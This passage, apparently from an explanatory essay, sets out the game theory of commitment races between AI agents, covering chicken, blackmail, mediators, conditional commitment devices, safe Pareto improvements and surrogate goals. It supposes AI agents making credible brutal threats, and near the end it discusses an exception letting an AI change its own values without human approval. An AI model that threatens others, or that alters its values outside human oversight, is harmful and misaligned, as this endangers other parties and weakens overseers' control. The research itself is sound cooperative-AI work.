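His second reason is that AI agents can more easily make their commitments credible, especially if others can observe their reasoning. Bluffing is then impossible, and he thinks agents would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. But observing another agent's reasoning requires access that rival companies may not provide. An opponent who could run an agent's program without reading it would learn how it behaves in the situations tested, but not necessarily in others.

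Third, some AI bullies may be hard to retaliate against. One reader thought this would make threats less important, because a much stronger agent can usually take what it wants. Threats would then matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them. Kokotajlo agreed that power may matter more than bargaining skill, but noted that agents could still race to commit.

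His fourth reason is that AI agents may care less about reputation, and caring about reputation gives people a reason to resist bullies. But it also gives bullies a reason to carry out their threats. The blackmailer who faces a series of victims would not carry out her threat against one who refused if her discount factor were below 10/11. If agents care little about the future, their threats will be credible only if they can bind themselves in some other way, so the fourth reason depends heavily on the first two.

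The fifth is that people do make brutal threats, especially under anarchy, and we should want AI systems to be less likely to do so. This is a reason for developers to hold AI agents to a higher standard than people, but it isn't evidence that the agents will behave worse than people do.

Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and didn't claim that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. In September 2020 he added that he considered this one of the most important problems to think about.

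### Giving in slightly too rarely

The simplest defence against threats is to refuse every demand. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered this in a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One always carries out his threats and has a bomb that would kill them both, which lets him force the other to work for him. The other escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The first man later forgets about this change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, so the first man sets off the bomb and kills them both.

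Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed timeless decision theory, proposed a much simpler defence in response to Kokotajlo. Suppose Yudkowsky and another person have to divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other person would do better by accepting the fair split. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because Yudkowsky's response depends only on how much the other person demands.

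In chicken, suppose the fair outcome is that both swerve and get 0. If the opponent insists on going straight and the player swerves with probability *y*, the opponent's average payoff is

*y* − 10(1 − *y*).

This is below 0 if *y* is below 10/11, so a player who swerves just under 10/11 of the time removes her opponent's gain from going straight. If the opponent goes straight anyway, she averages about −2.73, compared with −2 if she always swerved.

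How much this helps depends on how many opponents would go straight whatever she did. Suppose the others learn her policy and go straight only if it benefits them. The last column gives the largest share of opponents who can go straight regardless of her policy before she would do better to give in every time.

| Response to an opponent who goes straight | Her payoff | The opponent's payoff | Largest share who ignore her policy |
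|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −2 | 1 | — |
| Swerve just under 10/11 of the time | −2.73 | Just below 0 | 73% |
| Always go straight | −10 | −10 | 20% |

The defence also loses much less payoff than sending a copier, which retaliates against a constant threat nearly every time, far more often than necessary.

A worse crash hardly changes the average payoff of a player who uses Yudkowsky's defence. If a crash gave each player −100, she would need to resist only about 1% of demands, and would average −2.97 when tested. Her average never falls below −3, however bad the crash, because she resists less often as the damage grows. This limit on her average loss does little to help a player who can't survive even one crash.

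The 10/11 rule also assumes that she responds to what the opponent actually does. If she can only simulate him separately, she often resists on the wrong occasions, as the copier does. An opponent who goes straight half the time then averages about 0.20 and profits from the threat. If she could work out his overall probability *q* of going straight, she could deter him by going straight herself with a probability slightly above *q*/(2 + 9*q*). This threshold is 1/11 if he always goes straight and 1/13 if he does so half the time.

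### Opponents who disagree, and opponents who didn't look

Yudkowsky's defence still works fairly well if two agents have different ideas of what is fair. In the lane with 100 minutes to divide, A thinks B should get 50, so it agrees to B's demand for 62.5 with a probability just below 80%. B thinks A should get 37.5, so if A demands 50 instead, B agrees with a probability just below 75%. They fail to agree in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, which is wasteful but far better than never agreeing.

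However, an opponent can use the same method to change someone's idea of fairness. One commenter imagined a player who checks which standard of fairness the other player uses and punishes them more the further it is from his own. Anyone who responds to these incentives has a reason to adopt his standard. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward each other for trying to be one level more sophisticated, and that he would refuse to be exploited this way. The commenter answered that refusing also hurts the agent who refuses, and asked why most very capable agents should share Yudkowsky's view of which incentives are legitimate.

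The defence deters only opponents who take it into account. DiGiovanni thinks people often assume that others will give the best reply to a policy of fair demands. But someone who adopts such a policy has deliberately stopped adjusting to others' demands, and the others may have done the same. Even a sensible agent may have committed to going straight because it expected most opponents to give in, and its commitment still binds it when it meets one that doesn't.

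A few opponents who always give in can make such a commitment profitable. Suppose a company has to commit its robot before knowing which opponents it will meet. If a fifth of them always give in, the rest need to resist at least 11.4% of the time to remove the gain from going straight. If half always give in, the rest need to resist at least 18.2% of the time, and each of them then averages −3.45 against a robot committed to going straight. Giving in with probability slightly less than 10/11 therefore works only if the threatener can recognise the player who uses this policy, or if nearly everyone uses it.

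Another commenter, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, doubted that it had a good solution even in theory, because nobody had shown how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

### Whether advanced agents would avoid the race

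Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from the prisoner's dilemma. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect, and he suggests being equally sceptical of commitment races. DiGiovanni thinks this comparison overlooks a difference between the two problems.

In a *collective action problem*, the agents agree on a better outcome and need a way to reach it. The prisoner's dilemma usually has this form, and conditional commitments can solve it. In a *bargaining problem*, the agents prefer different efficient outcomes. Chicken is a standard example. Greater intelligence may give agents new ways to carry out an agreement, but it doesn't determine which one they should choose. DiGiovanni notes that the prisoner's dilemma can also become a bargaining problem if the players can coordinate their random choices,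 since they may then disagree about how to share the gains.

The agents could still avoid conflict if they all reasoned in the same way and knew it. DiGiovanni doubts that they will. Two agents may accept the same decision theory but differ in their evidence, their models of the situation and the shortcuts they use for calculations too long to do exactly. They may also face important negotiations well before they are as capable as this argument requires. Like Kokotajlo, he nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to the reasons people give for being sure of it.

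One of those reasons is *updatelessness*, the idea behind UDT, which means choosing a policy in advance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Some people expect superintelligent agents to be updateless and so have no need to rush into commitments.

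Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, thinks this only changes what the race is about. An agent that lets its choice depend on what it learns about an opponent can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit that dependence. Ignoring what it learns would prevent this, but the agent may then crash. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can also exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned.

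Suppose two updateless robots both refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands. Each relies on its original estimate of how likely the other is to go straight. If both estimates are 5%, both robots go straight and crash. This can happen even if both follow their decision theory perfectly, because each started out believing that the other would probably swerve.

Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide how later choices should depend on what the agent learns, and that different starting beliefs lead to different decisions.

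Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will make coordination easier. As an agent becomes more capable, it finds it easier to beat a human at the board game Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. He thinks coordination may be more like playing the copy, because agents that find better ways to cooperate also find better ways to take a little more for themselves. It is also unclear which agents would last longest, since those that never adjust to others risk ruinous conflicts, while those that always adjust may gradually lose their resources to bullies.

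*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The post argued that agents face little time pressure, because an agent can think for as long as it needs about what to demand, provided that it commits before simulating the other side. Each agent would then choose a moderate demand, knowing that the other was also committing before running any simulation.

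The post proposed a rule to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. If we apply the same rule to larger demands, each extra point that both sides demand lowers each side's share by three points. Demands of 60% leave them with 20% each, and demands of two-thirds leave them with nothing. The rule also needs something the agents can divide, so it wouldn't help two robots that have each committed to driving on in a narrow lane.

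Within days, on 13 April 2025, the post's author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be open to a threat while still deciding what to commit to. On 16 April they described a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an opponent has made itself unable to change its demand, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. An agent might add an exception to its own commitment and give in to such opponents, as long as they became "rocks" without knowing about the exception. This seems safe, since the exception can't encourage opponents who know about it. But if many agents reason this way, becoming a rock without looking at other agents' commitments is a winning strategy again.

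A reader replied that refusing a rock punishes whoever decided to create it. If most rocks came from people who wanted to make unfair demands, other agents would have reason to refuse them all. The author thought this might be right, but only if simple agents could somehow be influenced by how more complex agents would respond to them. By then, the author was defending the pie rule mainly as a way to limit the damage when two commitments overlap slightly.

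In DiGiovanni's *High-level model* (2026), agents can commit at different times and in stages. The model has two phases, separated by the moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. Before that moment, an agent can commit to part or all of its program, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Afterwards, the programs make their demands and either reach an agreement or carry out what the agents committed to do if bargaining failed.

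The programs can be conditional. One might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. An agent may also have a reason to close the channel through which it would see the other's demand. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it. Bob might make a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will see it and adjust. By closing the channel, she shows him that his demand can't influence her. But Bob may do the same, and then neither will know the other's demand until it is too late to change their own.

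DiGiovanni has since pointed out that Alice's program could also treat Bob differently if he looked at it before choosing his own. She might demand more from a Bob who looked, because she expects him to be trying to avoid conflict. In chicken, suppose Alice always goes straight against a Bob who looked, and goes straight with probability *q* against one who didn't. If Bob looks, the best he can get is −2. If he swerves without looking, he averages −2*q*, which is better unless *q* is 1. If *q* is below 1/9, he does better still by going straight without looking. So Bob never looks, and if he underestimates *q*, he may go straight and crash.

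For this reason, the model doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium would require each agent to predict the other's program correctly, and both may have reasons not to find out what it is. DiGiovanni doubts that they could learn enough from each other's past behaviour, because earlier encounters may have been less important or taken place under stronger rules. For example, a delivery robot that has always given way when carrying groceries may not do so when carrying a donor heart.

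## Arrangements that can prevent the crash

Two companies that can't predict each other's robots may still be able to agree, before the robots meet, on a procedure for deciding which robot gives way. Each procedure below requires the companies to share something first, such as a mediator, readable code or a register of commitments, and most also give the companies something new to disagree about.

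### A mediator who tells each robot only its own move

A public coin toss that decides who goes straight prevents crashes, but gives each robot an average payoff of −1/2. A mediator can do better by keeping part of the result secret. For example, a traffic computer could choose "both swerve" 80% of the time, "only A goes straight" 10% of the time and "only B goes straight" 10% of the time, then tell each robot only its own move.

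A robot that hears "go straight" knows the other has heard "swerve", so it goes straight and gets 1. A robot that hears "swerve", as each does in 90% of meetings, can't tell which instruction the other has heard. The chance that the other is going straight is then 1/9, and at exactly that chance swerving and going straight have the same average payoff, so the robot has no reason to disobey. The robots never crash, and each averages −0.1, compared with −0.22 in the mixed equilibrium.

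This is a correlated equilibrium because neither robot gains by ignoring its signal if the other robot follows its own. The signals can be public, like traffic lights, or private, as here. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's signal tells it nothing new about the other players' signals.

The mediator can't recommend mutual swerving more than 80% of the time. Let *s* be the probability that both swerve and *r* the probability of each lopsided outcome. A robot that hears "swerve" and disobeys gains 1 if the other is swerving and loses 8 if the other is going straight, so it obeys only if *s* is at most 8*r*. Since *s* + 2*r* = 1, *s* is at most 4(1 − *s*), and therefore at most 0.8. Having the mediator recommend some crashes doesn't help, and no correlated equilibrium of the running game has a combined payoff above −0.2.

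The robots need to meet only once and don't have to inspect each other's code, but they need a mediator they both trust and private channels to it. If A overhears that both robots are supposed to swerve, A will go straight. A random event that both can see, such as the last digit of a published temperature, can't replace the mediator because each robot would know the other's instruction. Such an event could only decide which of the single-play equilibria they use, as the coin toss does.

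Each robot must also expect the other to obey. If the mediator recommends mutual swerving 80% of the time, a robot that always goes straight against an obedient one averages −0.1, the same as if it had obeyed, while the obedient robot's average falls to −2.8. A cautious mediator would recommend mutual swerving slightly less often. At 75%, two obedient robots average −0.125 each, while a robot that always went straight against an obedient one would average −0.375, so it would do worse by ignoring the mediator.

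The companies may not agree to use a mediator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each chicken player expects to go straight while the other swerves, neither will see a lottery as an improvement. A company that puts the chance of the other robot going straight at 5% expects 0.45 from going straight without a mediator, so it turns down the −0.1 it expects with one. If both companies think this way, their robots crash. A company might also pretend to be this confident to get a more favourable lottery.

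### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

If companies can bind their robots, they don't need instructions that each robot would want to follow. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) studied games in which each player submits a *commitment device* that responds to the other players' devices. One example is the program that goes straight against anything but an exact copy of itself. This program works even if the robots meet only once.

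Their framework newly allows a device to control whether its owner's information is disclosed. In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if the second country refuses. The first country doesn't know whether the second is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two sites is the second country's weak point, which the first country could then attack. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks its opponent is probably weak, it offers too little and they go to war. With conditional devices, the second country can admit the inspectors only if the first has bound itself to offer an acceptable share and leave the weak point alone.

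The same problem can arise in the lane. Suppose robot B may have a padded frame that reduces its loss in a crash from 10 to 1. A padded B always prefers to go straight, since its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is padded and expects an unpadded B to swerve, so A goes straight and crashes into every padded B. If B proved that it was padded, A would swerve, but the proof would also reveal B's design to a competitor. B's device could instead reveal the design only to a device that will use it for this one decision and nothing else.

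Di Giovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for these games. The players can reach any payoffs that some joint plan would produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold her to without revealing their private information to her. The theorem assumes that the players agree on how likely each kind of private information is and that nobody can fake a disclosure. The players also need a random signal that they all trust. A natural event that everyone can observe would be enough, because the devices bind the players to follow it.

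In the running game, the theorem requires only that each player gets at least −2. Mutual swerving qualifies, as do the coin toss and the outcome in which A always goes straight and B always swerves. Each is an equilibrium if both companies bring the device designed for it. If A brings the device for mutual swerving and B brings one under which only B goes straight, neither device recognises the other, so both carry out their punishment and the robots crash.

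Di Giovanni and Clifton also designed a program that checks what the other programs do instead of whether they are identical. It extends the copying program to players with private information. An opponent can exploit it slightly, and the players still have to agree on which outcome to aim for.

Another difficulty is proving that the code a company shows is the code that will control its robot. Reading that code may also reveal secrets the device is supposed to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Di Giovanni and Clifton also doubt that neural networks from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers planned for it.

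### Giving up options in small steps

Companies that don't want to bind themselves all at once could take turns giving up options. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a form of disarmament in which players alternately remove some of their own options, each checking that the other has done so before removing more. AI developers could do this by adding code that prevents a program from randomising in certain ways.

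Suppose both companies have already capped their robots' chance of going straight at 10%. Because this is below 1/9, each robot does best by going straight as often as its cap allows, and both average −0.19. If A lowers its cap to 9%, its average falls by only 0.001. If B then does the same, both average −0.163. Each company has a reason to keep lowering its cap if the other will stop lowering its own whenever the first company stops.

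The robots meet only once, but the companies deal with each other repeatedly beforehand, so the process has some of the same problems as a repeated game. The company that takes a known last step gains nothing by taking it, so the steps should have no fixed end. The first step is even harder, because if A caps its robot at 10% while B's has no cap, B's robot can go straight every time and leave A with −2. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that disarmament can't always reach a good outcome, and that working out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

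### A waiting period before a commitment binds

The *boomerang* protocol gives agents in a commitment race time to learn what the others have committed to before their own commitments bind. It is named after an imagined steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it away, giving her one last chance to catch it.

Both agents use a register, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment arrives and later enforces it. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, say one minute. Before the minute is up, the agent sends the register a sealed decision to keep or revoke its commitment, and the register opens the decision afterwards. The agent that registered second can make its decision depend on the first agent's, but the first agent can't make its decision depend on the second's.

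Suppose A registers "go straight" one second into the race, and B registers the same commitment a second later, before seeing A's message. During the waiting period, both discover the clash. B sends a sealed decision to revoke its commitment if A keeps its own, and A sends a decision to keep. A gets 1 and B gets −2, but they don't crash.

B can't do better by secretly deciding to keep its commitment whatever A does. If A revokes and swerves, B gets 1 with either decision. If A keeps its commitment, B gets −2 by revoking and −10 by keeping. B's decision to keep its commitment could help only if A knew about it before making its own decision, and the seal prevents this. A should keep its commitment unless it thinks there is at least a 3/11 chance (about 27%) that B will keep its own regardless.

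An agent therefore has a reason to break the seal. The protocol discourages this by letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. But B could announce that it will keep its commitment and could pay a trusted intermediary to seal that decision, so that nobody else has the proof needed to cancel the commitment. If the intermediary has always done what its clients announced, A may believe B and back down.

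If the agents meet repeatedly, B might accept a crash today to build a reputation for never revoking. Making the agents anonymous would prevent this, but would also prevent them from earning a good reputation.

The protocol deliberately leaves the race to register first in place, and it may start others. Sending a sealed decision very early suggests that the sender has decided not to revoke, so agents might race to send theirs early unless the register refuses early decisions. Agents can also commit outside the register, so it helps only if those commitments are harder to make or less convincing than registered ones.

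The agents can use the waiting period to improve on the lopsided outcome. B could offer A 1.5 to revoke its commitment, and both would then swerve. A would get 1.5 instead of 1, and B would get −1.5 instead of −2. A needs to know that B will pay, so a further rule lets A's earlier decision depend on B's later one if B allows it. But A may keep refusing in the hope of a larger payment, and if it refuses too late, B has no time to make another offer.

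Agents that could make their demands revocable may still choose not to. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* considers two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, which the other can verify only after a delay. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash. But an opponent that knows this has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a demand it can't revoke.

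### Why a cheaper crash can make both worse off

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case risks from advanced AI, published the agenda in April 2026. The agenda focuses on making conflict less harmful when it does happen. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two sides that would have fought a war might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead.

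The obvious way to do this in chicken is to make the crash less damaging, perhaps by fitting both robots with bumpers. Both robots benefit if they don't change their behaviour, but bumpers also make going straight less risky. The table compares the averages when each robot still goes straight 1/9 of the time with the averages in the new mixed equilibrium.

| Payoff from a crash | Average if behaviour stays the same | Chance of going straight in the new equilibrium | Average in the new equilibrium |
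|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.22 | 1/9 | −0.22 |
| −6 | −0.17 | 1/5 | −0.40 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 1/2 | −1.00 |
| −2 | −0.12 | 1 | −2.00 |

With a crash payoff of −3, the robots crash in one of every four meetings instead of one in 81, and they do worse than they would without the bumpers. To benefit from the milder crash, they need to choose their moves as if its payoff were still −10.

### Renegotiating after the demands clash

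*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) separates the original choice from what happens after a clash. Each company submits a *renegotiation program* that contains an ordinary program, called its default. In chicken, these programs would work as follows.

1. If the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate, the program does whatever its default would do.
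2. If the opponent's program does renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the defaults would crash and both programs propose the same better outcome, the robots carry out that outcome.
4. Otherwise, the robots do what their defaults chose.

The programs have to read each other's code, but the game needs to be played only once. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if a player is certain nobody will punish her for being willing to renegotiate, she always does at least as well, by her own estimate, with some program of this kind as without one.

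However, the two programs may propose different outcomes. If A proposes that both swerve and B proposes that only A swerves, they still crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the *SPI selection problem*. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program list several outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program lists. The programs then use a fixed rule to choose from the outcomes on both lists.

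Each player can safely list outcomes that are no better for the opponent than the opponent's worst Pareto-efficient outcome. In the running game, a player's worst Pareto-efficient outcome is swerving alone, which gives −2. A can therefore list every outcome that gives B exactly −2 and A at least −2, and B can do the same with the roles reversed. Both lists include the outcome in which each gets −2. The robots could produce it with a shared lottery in which they crash 20% of the time and otherwise both swerve.

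This guarantees each player at least −2 even if both are too stubborn to accept anything fairer. That is much better than crashing for certain but much worse than the mixed equilibrium. It helps only if the guarantee doesn't change what the players demand in the first place. If a clash always ends in −2, a robot facing an opponent that goes straight gets −2 whether it swerves or not. It may as well go straight every time, and if both robots do this, both get −2 every time.

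DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out some of these responses by assuming a player is certain that adding such outcomes to her list won't make the opponent's program less accommodating. In his agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published program needs revising, because it makes the fallback offer unconditionally, which leaves an opponent little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. He expects a conditional offer to fix this, but says researchers still need to confirm it formally.

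### What it means to leave bargaining positions unchanged

There are at least two ways to check that an agent isn't making higher demands because it has a safety net. Under *participation independence*, its demands are what they would have been if the opponent hadn't joined the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, they are what they would have been if the agent had known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't join.

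Suppose company A expects most of its opponents to join, so it programs its robot to go straight half the time against everyone. The robot treats members and outsiders alike, which satisfies participation independence. But A would have programmed it to go straight 1/9 of the time if it had expected to meet only outsiders, which violates foreknowledge independence. An outsider that goes straight 1/9 of the time averages −1.39 against A's robot instead of −0.22, and the two crash in one meeting in 18 instead of one in 81.

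DiGiovanni considers the argument for participation independence simpler. If an agent's demands don't depend on whether its opponent joins, the opponent can't weaken its own position by joining. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. If it is, a company may have to adopt the safety net before making any other decision about how its AI will bargain.

*Surrogate goals* are another way to keep demands unchanged, and they suit blackmail better than chicken. A company gives its AI an extra goal that the company doesn't otherwise care about, and makes the AI respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against its real ones. Suppose a delivery robot dislikes having its bell rung as much as it dislikes a crash. A blackmailer can then threaten to ring the bell, which is easier than causing a crash. If the robot refuses and the blackmailer carries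 out the threat, the bell rings and nobody gets hurt.

The blackmailer must be able to verify that the robot is as likely to give in to the new threat as to the threat of a crash. If the robot gives in less often, the blackmailer may go back to threatening a crash, and if it gives in more often, it attracts more blackmail. The robot also has to treat the bell as a real loss when deciding how much to concede, or its owner may be tempted to make it refuse every demand.

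### Playing for tokens instead

Another approach is to replace the whole game with one that has the same structure and better payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that players will make corresponding choices in two games with the same structure if neither game has strictly dominated actions. Under this assumption, the approach doesn't require anyone to predict those choices.

"The same structure" means that each player's new payoffs are her old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Changing only the crash payoff doesn't meet this condition, which is why bumpers can change behaviour. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct replacements with the same structure using *token games*. The players first bind themselves to take real actions according to the moves they will write down, then write down those moves, which have no direct effect.

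Their theorems imply that the running game has no improvement of this kind if the companies can only choose joint actions and pay each other. The total payoff is highest when both robots swerve, so any change that helped one robot there would hurt the other. If both payoffs stay at 0 there, the other outcomes can't be improved either. Each player has payoffs both above and below 0, so stretching the scale around 0 would lower the negative payoffs, and shrinking it would lower the positive ones.

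An outside investor makes an improvement possible. The companies agree that their real robots will always swerve, whatever the tokens show. They then make payments based on the token result, so that each company ends up with its original payoff for that result. If the tokens show a crash, each company pays the investor 10. If only one token goes straight, the company whose token swerved pays 1 to the other company and 1 to the investor.

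The investor pays for this right in advance. If everyone expects the mixed equilibrium, the investor will receive 20 with probability 1/81 and 1 with probability 16/81, so the right is worth 4/9 on average. The companies split that price and get 2/9 each, which exactly offsets their average loss and leaves both with the same average as mutual swerving. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the arrangement works like insurance in reverse, because the companies receive money first and pay when things go badly.

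The companies must be able to pay the 10, and the investor must have no influence over the tokens. The companies also shouldn't learn the price before choosing, because it could reveal how the investor expects them to play. Two separate pairs of companies could do without an investor by agreeing to pay their losses to each other. These arrangements require an enforceable contract and losses that money can compensate, but not repeated meetings or readable robot code.

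### Whether AI agents will use these arrangements

DiGiovanni thinks AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but he isn't certain enough to ignore the problem. In his agenda, he proposes testing whether current models make hasty commitments that would rule out these improvements. His informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

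The theory also has gaps. The 2024 results assume that agents commit independently of each other, which excludes an agent that announces its commitment early to influence others. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but he wants to check it more carefully. The agents also have to verify how their opponents would have behaved if they had refused to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a later post about reasons to refuse, one of which is to signal aggressiveness.

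Developers could also rule out an arrangement by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult a human.
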